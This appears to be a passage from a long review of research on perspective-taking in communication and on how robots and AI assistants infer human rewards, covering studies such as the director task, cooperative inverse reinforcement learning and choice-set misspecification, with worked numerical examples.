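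In 2011, Brown-Schmidt and Hanna also criticized the experiment for having no version in which the director could see the tempting object too. The control version removed the object instead. If the director could see all three candles, "the small candle" would mean the smallest, and nearly every listener would presumably pick it. When the director couldn't see the smallest candle, listeners reached for it in only 23% of trials. By that comparison, knowing what the director could see prevented most of the errors, but not all.

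### Knowing what a partner sees, and using it

Keysar, Lin and Barr tried several ways of making the director's ignorance obvious, including the bag, the swapped roles and a director who was plainly mistaken about the hidden object. None of these methods reduced the errors, according to *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* (Wang, Ciranova and colleagues, 2020). Wang and colleagues suspected that listeners already knew what the director could see but didn't work out what this meant for her instructions.

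They tested 68 people on a computer version. Everyone learned that the director couldn't see into certain slots and therefore couldn't ask for anything in them. The introduction then gave a sample instruction, "nudge the short torch one slot left". Half the participants heard only that they should consider the director's perspective when following it. The experimenter told the other half that they might be tempted to move the shortest torch, but that the director couldn't see it and so must mean the middle-sized one. Both groups then saw the frame from her side.

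Participants chose the hidden object 56% of the time without the worked example and 5% of the time with it. Those who hadn't heard the example went on making errors in about half of the trials even after their first correct answer, which suggests that the example did more than clarify the rules. Those who had heard it still made errors about 9% of the time after their first correct answer, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the task remained difficult for people who understood it.

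A second experiment, with 100 participants, separated the two parts of the example.

| What the introduction spelled out | Hidden object chosen |
|---|---|
| Which torch she can't mean, and which one she must mean | 9% |
| Only which torch she must mean | 13% |
| Only which torch she can't mean | 21% |
| Neither | 38% |

Only the hint about what the director must mean had a statistically significant effect. Warning people against the tempting answer helped less than showing them how to find the right one. Similarly, a user may know that an assistant can't see their calendar and still not type in the date.

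### Mixing two perspectives

Listeners who look at the right duck before hearing its name are clearly not ignoring the speaker's view, and listeners who grab the smallest candle are clearly not relying on it alone. In 2016 Heller, Parisien and Stevenson proposed that listeners consider both views at once and give each a weight. Mozuraitis, Stevenson and Heller, in *Combining Multiple Perspectives in Language Production*, extended the idea to speakers, who tailor their words to the listener imperfectly. For a speaker, the formula is

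P(phrase) = w × P(phrase | partner's view) + (1 − w) × P(phrase | own view)

Here w is the weight on the partner's view, whereas in the curse-of-knowledge formula it measured the influence of a person's own knowledge. When w is 1, the speaker talks as if only the partner's view existed, and when w is 0, as if only their own did.

Heller and Stevenson (2018), in *Modelling reference production using the simultaneity approach*, applied the formula to an experiment by Vanlangendonck and colleagues, in which the speaker could see objects that the listener couldn't. The speaker had to describe a candle, and a bigger candle was visible only to the speaker. Since the listener saw just one candle, "the candle" was enough. When there really was only one candle, speakers used the bare phrase 87.6% of the time. When both people could see two candles, they used it 1% of the time. The best-fitting w was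 0.916, which gives

0.916 × 87.6% + 0.084 × 1% = 80.3%

Speakers actually said "the candle" 79.8% of the time.

In that situation an egocentric speaker does no harm, because the listener will still find "the small candle". In another condition the speaker saw three candles and the listener saw only the two larger ones, so the speaker should have called the middle one "the small candle". A speaker who says "the medium candle" may leave the listener guessing. With the same weight w, the predicted rate of correct phrases was 89.2%, and the actual rate was 89.9%. Apparently speakers didn't pay more attention to the listener's view when a misunderstanding was more likely. Fitting one weight to two results is an easy test to pass, but Heller and Stevenson also estimated w for each of 18 speakers from half of their trials. These estimates predicted the speakers' choices in the other half, with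 correlations above 0.9.

The weight w changes with the situation. In an experiment with deceptive objects, such as a crayon shaped like a Lego brick, the speaker had seen what the object was for and the listener had not. The best estimate of w was only 0.48. Speakers in this experiment had to remember that the listener had missed the demonstration, whereas in the candle experiment a different background colour marked the candles that the listener couldn't see. People who write to an AI assistant are more like the speakers in the deceptive-object experiment, since nothing on the screen marks what the assistant doesn't know.

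Mixing may also fail when two people hold contradictory beliefs, according to *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension* (Barr, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025). The speaker looked at a screen, prepared a description and turned away. The listener then saw one object change into another, and so knew that what the speaker had seen was out of date. In some displays, the size word alone identified the target from the speaker's view, the listener's view or both. If listeners mixed the two views, they should have been fastest when both allowed an early answer, slowest when neither did, and in between when only one did. Instead, they found the target early only when both views allowed it. In the first experiment, they were even slower when the views conflicted than when neither allowed an early answer. Barr and colleagues suggest that listeners either stop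 drawing inferences from the size word when views conflict or can't keep two incompatible views in mind. The formula is therefore better supported for a partner who lacks information than for one who is mistaken.

### Who is expected to do the work

The formula doesn't explain where w comes from. Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller (2020) called this an open question, and Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021), in *The Division of Labor in Communication*, proposed an answer. Keeping a partner's view in mind takes effort, so people should do it only as far as it pays:

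value of w = chance of being understood − c × w

where c is the cost of full attention to the partner's view. If attention is free, both people should set w to 1. In the simulations of Hawkins and colleagues, with c at 0.2, the best weight was 0.36 for the speaker and 0.51 for the listener. At much higher costs it fell to zero. The speaker's 0.36 is the weight at which the simulated speaker switches from "the square" to "the blue square". The speaker would add a second detail, "the blue checked square", only from 0.72 upwards, and at this cost the extra attention wasn't worth it.

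The chance of being understood also depends on the partner's effort. Take a listener in the director task, and let q be the probability that the director's words fit a hidden object as well as the right one. When they do, a listener who ignores the director's view picks the wrong object half the time. The chance of a correct choice is then 1 − q(1 − w)/2, so full attention raises it by q/2. If the listener expects a careful director, with q at 0.1, full attention gains 5 percentage points. With c at 0.2, the effort costs as much as 20 points, so the listener does best to ignore the director's view and still be right 95% of the time. But if every instruction in fact fits a hidden object, this listener will be right only half the time. The mistakes come from a reasonable expectation that the director didn't meet. (In this simplified version the best w is always 0 or 1, whereas the full simulation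 also produces weights in between.)

For this explanation to work, real directors must be more careful than the scripted ones. The first experiment tested whether speakers allow for objects they can't see. Strangers played online in pairs, 83 of which remained after exclusions. The speaker sent text messages describing one object in a three-by-three grid, where objects varied in shape, colour and texture. In some rounds, curtains covered two cells on the speaker's side. Even when the target was the only object of its shape that the speaker could see, so that a word like "star" would have identified it, speakers used an average of 1.3 more words when there were curtains. A visible object of the same shape added only 0.6 words. Listeners chose the wrong object in 2.5% of rounds.

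The speakers' estimated w was close to 1, so this experiment gave no evidence of mixing. Hawkins and colleagues think the game was so easy that attention took almost no effort. Their formula for effort allows for this, but they didn't measure effort separately, which makes the explanation hard to test.

In the second experiment, 116 pairs played an online version of the 2003 director task with its original objects. Directors in one group had to send the original scripted messages for the critical objects, while those in the other could write what they liked. Listeners chose the hidden object 51% of the time after scripted messages and 20% after free ones. Hawkins and Goodman's earlier, smaller experiments had found 43% and 24%.

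Independent judges rated how well each description fitted the right object and the hidden one. The scripted descriptions fitted the hidden object at least as well as the right one, while the directors' own descriptions fitted the right one much better. Directors wrote things like "the clear audio cassette tape" even when they could see only one object called tape. They couldn't know which details would help, so the added detail sometimes didn't prevent a mistake. Most of the remaining errors came from three of the eight sets of objects, and the worst set contained two hairbrushes, one round and one flat.

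Listeners' error rate across both groups also fell, from 43% on the first critical instruction to 30% on the fourth. Hawkins and colleagues take this as a sign that listeners pay more attention once they learn how little help to expect. But they had also predicted that the gap between the groups would shrink, since only the scripted directors were unusually unhelpful, and they found no evidence that it did. Players also learned of each mistake and had to try again, so they may simply have become better at the task. The experiment is convincing evidence that listeners do better with ordinary speakers than with scripted ones, but weaker evidence that they adjust their effort to a particular partner.

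Wang and colleagues' worked example fits both explanations. It may have taught participants an inference that they don't readily make, or it may have shown them that this director wouldn't help, so they would have to do the work themselves.

### Expecting a capable partner

If people divide the work in this way, those who expect a capable partner will do less themselves. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a short description also fits something only the listener can see, and that a speaker will type a longer one only if it raises the chance of being understood by more than 5 percentage points. If the speaker thinks the listener's w is 0.5, they expect the short description to fail 0.4 × 0.5/2 = 10% of the time, so they type the longer one. If they think w is 0.9, they expect it to fail only 2% of the time, so they keep it short. If w is actually 0.5, the short description then fails five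 times as often as they expected.

The speaker in this example wants the same thing in both cases and changes the message only because of a belief about what the partner can do. An AI system that takes the short request as a complete statement of what the user wants would misread it, as in the flight example, where the belief was about what the partner knows.

The evidence for this consequence is indirect. Hawkins and colleagues expect adults to do more of the work of communicating when they talk to children, and experts to do more when they talk to novices, but neither of their experiments varied how capable the partner seemed. Their account also differs from the anchoring account, in which adjustment depends on how unlike oneself the partner seems. If people instead adjust according to how much work they expect the partner to do, users may tell an assistant less when it seems more capable.

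## Machines that read human behaviour as teaching (2014 to 2019)

People adapt, if imperfectly, to what a partner knows, and a partner who counts on this can learn more from them. Roboticists wanted machines to learn this way too. Their usual method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a person's reward function from behaviour by assuming that the person is simply doing the task well. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that this assumption excludes teaching. Someone who just makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches teaches it less than they could. A helpful person would also show it where the spare coffee is and what to do when the pot has stood on the hotplate too long.

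### A teacher and a learner who anticipate each other

The mathematics came from psychology. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) described a teacher who picks helpful examples and a learner who expects her to. If h is the idea she wants to convey and d the examples she picks, then

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

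The teacher favours examples that will leave the learner confident of the right idea. When α is 0 she picks at random from the examples that are true of the idea, and as α grows she picks the best ones more often. The learner applies Bayes' rule, using the teacher's probability of picking each example as the likelihood. Since each formula contains the other, one way to solve them is to start with a guess about how the teacher chooses, calculate what the learner would believe, use that to recalculate the teacher's choices, and repeat until nothing changes. The starting guess matters because the formulas can have more than one solution.

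An example from Milli and Dragan is small enough to work by hand. A robot knows that it may walk on pavement and thinks it equally likely that grass is allowed or forbidden. It watches a person cross a park. If grass is allowed, a person who only wants to get across takes the grass half the time and the pavement half the time. If grass is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. Suppose the robot sees her on the pavement. A literal reader calculates

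P(grass is allowed | pavement) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

Now suppose she is teaching. If grass is allowed, walking on it would make the literal reader certain that it is, while walking on the pavement would leave the reader's probability at 1/3. With α at 1, the value Shafto and colleagues used throughout, she chooses between grass and pavement in the ratio 1 to 1/3, so she takes the grass 75% of the time. A reader who expects this and sees her on the pavement gives "grass is allowed" a probability of 1/5. A teacher who expects that reader takes the grass five times out of six, and a reader who expects that teacher lowers the probability to 1/7. Further rounds give 1/9, 1/11 and so on, towards 0.

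Milli and Dragan's teacher always crosses the grass when it is allowed, so if she avoids it, their pragmatic robot's probability that grass is allowed drops to 0 after one step. The robot draws its conclusion from something the person didn't do, as did the assistant that drew a conclusion from a user's silence about overnight flights.

People choose examples in roughly this way. Shafto and colleagues asked 18 students to teach someone the position of a rectangle by marking two points on a screen, inside or outside it. After adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, and 97% of the outside points were close to the edge. Other students guessed the rectangle from marked points. Those who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while those who had picked the points themselves did not.

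### A game with one informed player

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled reward inference as a game called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. Only the human knows θ, which determines the reward, but both know the prior over θ. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either as a goal.

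"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) gives an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1.00, so if she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

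In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. Teaching helps even if the robot makes the usual assumption that nobody is teaching it, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned designers to expect experienced users to violate that assumption. In their simulations with 500 random reward functions, a standard algorithm learned more from demonstrations designed to instruct it than from expert ones.

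The best joint strategy requires the two players to coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality". In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) replaced the perfect human with one who follows the noisy-choice rule and considers how each action will change the robot's beliefs. They tested this in a simulated kitchen. In one scenario, the human wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad, and she waits for a turn instead of chopping spinach. A robot learns nothing useful from this if it assumes she acts as though the robot already knew the recipe. The pragmatic robot infers that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, so it helps her make soup.

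With four recipes and β at 5, the pragmatic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time. The standard pair, in which the human ignored the robot's inferences, did so 46% of the time. When the human was very erratic, with β at 1, the figures were 29% and 24%. The human was simulated and behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot expected, so the 97% is what pragmatic inference can achieve when the robot's model of the human is right.

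### Showing and doing

Mark Ho's experiments tested whether people teach by demonstration. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) recruited 60 people online for each of two experiments. In the first, participants moved a figure across a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the other group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching them. On trials where the route could reveal the goal early, participants who were showing a partner took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those who were only doing the task.

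The second experiment used coloured tiles. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the participant two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were just doing the task walked efficiently to the goal. Those who were showing visited a greater variety of safe colours and sometimes walked in loops, without losing points. They went back to a tile 1.38 times per round on average, compared with 0.10 for those just doing the task. A standard learning algorithm, which made no allowance for teaching, also recovered the true rewards better from the showing participants' paths than from the others'.

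Both groups knew the rules equally well, so the difference came from their goals. The experiments show that people teach when someone tells them a learner is watching and pays them for its success, but a person typing a request to an assistant may not think of it as a lesson.

### What the teacher has to know

All of these models depend on the teacher knowing what the learner already believes. In the first of the two teaching formulas, she chooses d by looking at P_learner(h | d), which depends on the learner's prior. She can't see that prior, so she has to use her own estimate of it. If b is her knowledge belief, the formula should read

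P_teacher(d | h, b) ∝ P_b(h | d)^α

where P_b is the conclusion she *expects* the learner to reach.

Suppose grass is allowed and the person in the park thinks the robot is already 95% sure of this. She expects a literal reader to be 90% sure after seeing her on the pavement and 100% sure after seeing her on the grass. Because she has so little to teach, she takes the grass only 52.5% of the time when α is 1. (If α were very large, she would still always take the grass, but only if doing so had no drawback for her.) The robot actually started at 50%. If it assumes she knows this, it expects her to take the grass 75% of the time when grass is allowed, so seeing her on the pavement lowers its estimate to 20%. The correct estimate, given how she actually chooses, is 32%, and a literal reader would reach 33%.

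A teacher who thinks the learner already knows therefore behaves almost exactly like someone who isn't teaching. The curse of knowledge can mislead a pragmatic machine in this way even when the person is trying to help it.

The researchers knew they were assuming that a teacher can tell what the learner believes. Shafto and colleagues noted that choosing only the best examples may be ideal for a teacher with perfect knowledge of the learner's prior and reasoning, but they preferred a moderate α because it tolerates mismatches between teacher and learner. Fisac and colleagues acknowledged that people can't observe a robot's beliefs, but assumed that people can infer them, and treated people's mistakes as noise. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) admitted in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* that their model treats changes in the observer's beliefs as certain, which they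 rarely are. Random noise is a poor model of people's mistakes about what a learner believes, because the curse of knowledge biases those mistakes in one direction.

The premise may matter more for assistants than for robots. *Show or Tell?* (2020) reports that teaching in words suffers more than teaching by demonstration when teacher and learner perceive different things, although demonstrations convey less nuance.

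### Why literal reading is more robust

A designer often can't tell whether people will try to teach a system or just do the task. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse, overlooking teaching or assuming it when someone is just doing the task.

To see what is at stake, suppose the robot in the park must next decide whether to take a shortcut across the grass. Using invented payoffs, the shortcut is worth 3 if grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't, and going round is worth 0. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot still crosses, because 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 is above zero. The pragmatic robot goes round. If grass is allowed half the time, the average payoffs are

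| | Person who teaches | Person who just walks |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the same order holds in every game in which human and robot share a payoff. Let H₀ be a person who just does the task and R₀ the literal robot, which responds to H₀ in the best possible way. H₁ is a person who teaches, and does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. R₁ is the pragmatic robot, which responds in the best possible way to H₁. If U is the payoff, then

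U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each step follows from one of the definitions. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so H₁ does at least as well with R₁ as with R₀. H₁ also does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so H₀ does at least as well with R₀ as with R₁. A literal robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. This holds even if the person isn't perfectly rational, as long as she does no worse by teaching than by not teaching.

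The literal robot does better in the worst case, but in the table the pragmatic robot does better on average when more than a third of people teach, so the theorem doesn't determine which robot to build. The theorem also doesn't show how large the gaps are, and it doesn't apply when the human and robot want different things.

Its most important gap is the case where someone tries to teach but is wrong about what the robot knows. Suppose a person is sure that the robot knows about the grass but not about the pavement, so she always takes the pavement to show that it's allowed. If the payoff is how often the robot guesses the rule about grass correctly, the literal robot scores 75% with people who just walk and only 50% with her. She does worse by teaching than by just walking, so the middle step of the proof fails. With the payoffs in the table, the literal robot would still do better with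 her than the pragmatic robot, averaging 1.0 rather than 0, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Tests on human data

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the demonstrations from Ho's coloured-tile experiment. Each robot used human models from Ho's 2018 work to guess which of the eight reward functions a person had in mind. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were showing, which is the situation the pragmatic robot was built for. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and it comes from a single task with about 30 people in each group.

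In simulations, where the humans followed the teaching model exactly, the pragmatic robot did beat the literal one, so real teachers must differ from the model. Some of them may not have been teaching. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people in the doing group better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the showing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one at 90%, so this explains only part of its loss with real people. Milli and Dragan attributed the rest to unknown differences between people and the model.

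They then gave the pragmatic robot a better human model, which mixed teaching and literal behaviour. This model predicted people's paths far more accurately, but the robot's guesses about rewards didn't improve. Milli and Dragan explained how this can happen with an artificial example. Put in terms of walkers, it has nine people who each want to reach A or B:

| | Left path | Middle path | Right path |
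|---|---|---|---|
| People who want A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People who want B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In one model, people who want B take the middle path a third of the time, which matches the data exactly. In another, they take it two thirds of the time. The accurate model gives the observed paths four times the probability that the inaccurate one does. Only the middle path tests the inference, because the left and right paths reveal the goal under either model. Starting from even odds, the accurate model gives A and B 50% each for someone on the middle path. The inaccurate model gives B 67%, which matches the data, since two of the three people who took that path wanted B. The inaccurate model does better only because its error offsets another one, the assumption of even odds when six of the nine people wanted B. In practice a designer rarely knows which errors offset each other, so a model that predicts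 human behaviour well may still be the wrong one for inferring what people want.

Human observers seem to handle the mismatch better than the pragmatic robot did. Ho and colleagues showed about 1,850 new people one of the same demonstrations each and asked which colours were safe. They told half of them that the demonstrator was trying to teach them, whether or not this was true. Demonstrations from the showing group raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.5, and believing that the demonstrator was teaching raised them by a factor of 1.14. They found no sign that this belief helped less when it was false. Perhaps people expect less of a teacher than the pragmatic robot was designed to.

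### Inferring less from some speakers

A reader can take a position between reading everything literally and assuming a perfect teacher. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) tested whether people draw stronger or weaker inferences depending on the speaker. Participants saw three objects, including a red square and a red triangle, and received the message "red". The speaker could have sent "triangle" but had no message for "square". A careful speaker who meant the triangle would have sent "triangle", so "red" from such a speaker probably means the square. Participants divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely each was to be the one the speaker meant.

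In the first experiment, with 79 participants, the square received an average of 70.8 points when participants thought an adult had sent the message and 57.3 when they thought a four-year-old had. The children had supposedly been writing to an alien, which might itself have changed how participants read the messages. A second experiment, with 160 participants, dropped the alien and added photographs of a child. The square then averaged 70.7 points for the adult and 62.2 for the child. The effect was no longer clear in a version that mentioned the child's age without photographs, so listeners may need a reminder before they take a speaker's limits into account. Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Even with an adult speaker, about two in five said they had guessed.

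Mayn and colleagues model the adjustment with a weight, λ (lambda), for the listener's confidence that the speaker chooses words carefully:

P(message | object) = λ × P(message | object, careful speaker) + (1 − λ) × P(message | object, literal speaker)

The probability that "red" means the square is 1 when λ is 1. It is still 2/3 when λ is 0, because a literal speaker who means the triangle says "red" only half the time. The averages for child speakers were below 2/3, so the formula can't fully explain them. Mayn and colleagues think many of these participants didn't consider the alternative messages at all.

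A robot could use the same formula. In the park example, let λ be the probability that the person is teaching. After seeing the person walk on the pavement, the robot should assign "grass is allowed" a probability of (1 − λ)/(3 − λ), which is 1/3 when λ is 0, 1/5 when it is 0.5 and 0 when it is 1. Milli and Dragan's mixed model was similar in principle and didn't improve the robot's guesses, so a robot that allows for both possibilities isn't guaranteed to do better than one that reads behaviour literally.

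An AI system would also need to base λ on what users think it knows, and not only on how well they reason.

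## How much a wrong human model distorts the inferred reward (2018 to 2022)

Milli and Dragan's theorem compares the damage from two mistaken human models, but it doesn't help a learner find out which model is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't show which model is right either. They illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only four tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite preferences, depending on what she believes.

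### Opposite wants that predict the same acts

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Every pair (p, R) has a reversed pair (−p, −R), where −p responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs predict the same behaviour.

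Under the noisy-choice rule, reversing the signs of both β and Q leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because exp(β × Q) equals exp((−β) × (−Q)). Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. She may value tea one unit more than coffee, with β at 1, or one unit less, with β at −1, which would mean she tends to pick the drink she likes less. Watching her make more of these choices won't show which is true, since both explanations predict 73%.

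When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest, such as one in which the person wants nothing and acts out a fixed list of behaviours. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is probably longer, because it must specify how large every bias is and why, for example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their results also depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language.

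A learner therefore needs *normative assumptions*, which it can't get from observing behaviour. One is that β is positive, which engineers assume so routinely that they rarely mention it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explored whether a learner could work out people's biases from data. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), the 2019 paper concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Another approach is to observe people when their goal is already known.

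### Learning what people believe

Reddy and colleagues did this with the simulated spacecraft by giving the learner the location of the landing pad. The learner can then work out which mistaken physics would best explain the player's steering, and use that physics to infer goals in new tasks. It needs several tasks with different known goals, so that one set of beliefs has to explain the player's behaviour in all of them. With only one task, any behaviour could be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the goal.

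Twelve people played the game with nine possible landing sites. The physics that best explained their play was slower than the game's actual physics. An assistant then worked out where each player expected the craft to go next and fired the thrusters that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

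However, the assisted craft also moved 30% more slowly, and Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether slowing the game alone would have helped as much. A player who understood the physics but reacted slowly might also look like one who believed the game was slower. The study with real players tested help with steering, while reward inference was tested only on simulated people, who had mixed up the controls on a seven-by-seven grid. A standard algorithm that ignored the mix-up failed to learn their rewards, while one that first learned their beliefs succeeded. Learning beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

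Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tried to learn both what people want and what they believe about a robot from their ratings of it. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood. An owner who doesn't know this has a mistaken capability belief, and may give the robot a low rating for correctly avoiding a hardwood living room. Gong and Zhang assume that people work out what the robot should do from their wants and beliefs, then rate it by how closely its behavior matches. They argue that the impossibility result doesn't apply to their method because they fix this rule in advance. But they admit that several combinations of wants and beliefs may still fit the same ratings, so what the method infers depends partly on its starting assumptions.

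Gong and Zhang ran a user study in which a robot fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but made it more likely to spill the coffee. One group rated a humanoid robot and another a wheeled one, and both saw the same seven demonstrations. They recruited 20 people online for each group and kept 12 valid responses from each. The humanoid was actually the less likely of the two to spill while holding an umbrella, but its raters expected more spilling (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). They also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). The method that inferred both beliefs and preferences also found that the humanoid's raters cared more about the robot getting wet, but the same method without beliefs found the opposite.

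A small calculation with invented numbers shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose that everyone values a spilled coffee at −10.

| | Humanoid | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance that the umbrella causes a spill | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that raters believe in | 50% | 20% |
| How much a wet robot bothers raters | 4 | 3 |
| Raters' expected loss from the umbrella | 5 | 2 |
| What they prefer in the rain | No umbrella | Umbrella |
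| What a learner using the real chances infers | A wet robot bothers them less than 1 | A wet robot bothers them more than 5 |

The real ratings were less clear-cut, because the people who rated the humanoid also gave it low marks when it went out in the rain without an umbrella. The study had 12 people per group and p-values of 0.047 and 0.027 for the two questions, so it is better evidence that a reversal can happen than that it happens often. The reversal was also in a comparison between two groups, not in any one person's preference for wet or dry robots.

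### Options the person never considered

People's beliefs about an AI system's capabilities also determine which options they consider. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied reward learners that are wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

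The same thing can happen when someone underrates an assistant. Suppose an assistant can claim compensation for delayed flights, but a user thinks it can't. After a delay, she considers only two options, asking for the airline's claim form (worth 1 to her) or dropping the matter (worth 0). She asks for the form. The assistant doesn't know whether she would like it to make the claim itself (worth 2) or would dislike that (worth −1), and it initially considers the two equally likely.

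If the assistant assumes that she considered all three options, with β at 2, it expects a user who would like the service to ask for the form 12% of the time and a user who would dislike it to ask 87% of the time. When she asks for the form, the assistant therefore lowers the probability that she would like the service from 50% to 12%, and after three delays and three requests, to about 1 in 400. But she never considered the service, so her requests are no evidence about whether she would like it, and the probability should still be 50%.

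The assistant does much better if it assigns a 50% chance that she doesn't know about the service. The probability that she would like it then falls to 36% after one request, and only to 34% after three. One mistaken belief can explain all three requests, so the later ones add little evidence. An assistant that treated her errors as independent random noise would wrongly count each request as separate evidence.

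Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes and tested each in 24 simulated cases, in which a robot learned from paths across a grid with lava. The table gives the mean *regret*, which is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the right options. The median regret was zero in every class.

| Class | Options the learner assumes | Best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
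| A1 | Leaves out some that the person considered | Person considered it | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds some that the person didn't consider | Person considered it | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Person considered it | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds some that the person didn't consider | Person didn't consider it | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | Person didn't consider it | 2.059 |

If the person would choose the same thing from the learner's set as from their own, swapping the two sets turns an A1 error into an A2 error with exactly the opposite regret. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is therefore zero when both errors are equally likely, though any single error may still help or hurt.

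In B3, the learner can infer the opposite of every preference the person has. One simulated person considered only two bad paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. Of all the paths in the learner's set, this one was the longest and had the most lava, so the learner inferred that the person liked both lava and long paths. This can't happen in B2, because the learner's set includes every option the person considered, including at least one worse than the person's choice.

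If the user with the delayed flight would like the assistant to make the claim, the assistant's error belongs to B2. It still learns correctly that she prefers the form to nothing, which is why B2 looks fairly mild on average, but it is wrong about whether she wants the service. If she had also thought of phoning the airline herself, and the assistant hadn't allowed for that, the error would belong to B3. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume a large set of options, because this makes B3 rarer. But when an assistant can do more than its users realise, assuming a large set leads it to misread their silence about the service. Freedman and colleagues also drew the sets of options in their test cases mostly at random, whereas people's beliefs about AI systems are wrong in particular directions.

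### When small errors in the model matter

No human model will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one leads to nearly correct inferred rewards. Hong and colleagues proved two results that seem to conflict. They measured a human model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour, which is how much worse, on average, the model predicts that behaviour than a perfect model would.

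Hong and colleagues' negative result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to fire a thruster. For any set of observations, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model expects in every situation, yet whose preferences the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. For example, suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner has to infer whether they prefer low or high numbers. They pick 1, so the learner infers that they prefer high numbers. In fact they prefer low numbers, but have an irrational liking for a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that it hardly changes their overall behaviour, but the only choice the learner saw falls inside it. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly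 the choices that the learner happens to observe.

Their positive result is a bound:

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the KL divergence, averaged over the situations the person meets, and c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. With plenty of data, the inferred θ fits better than the true one by at most D, because the true θ predicts the person's behaviour only D worse than a perfect model would, and no θ can predict better than a perfect model. If moving a distance d from the best fit always worsens the fit by at least (c/2) × d², then d² is at most 2D/c. The bound on the squared error is proportional to D, so a designer has to cut D to a quarter to halve the bound on the error.

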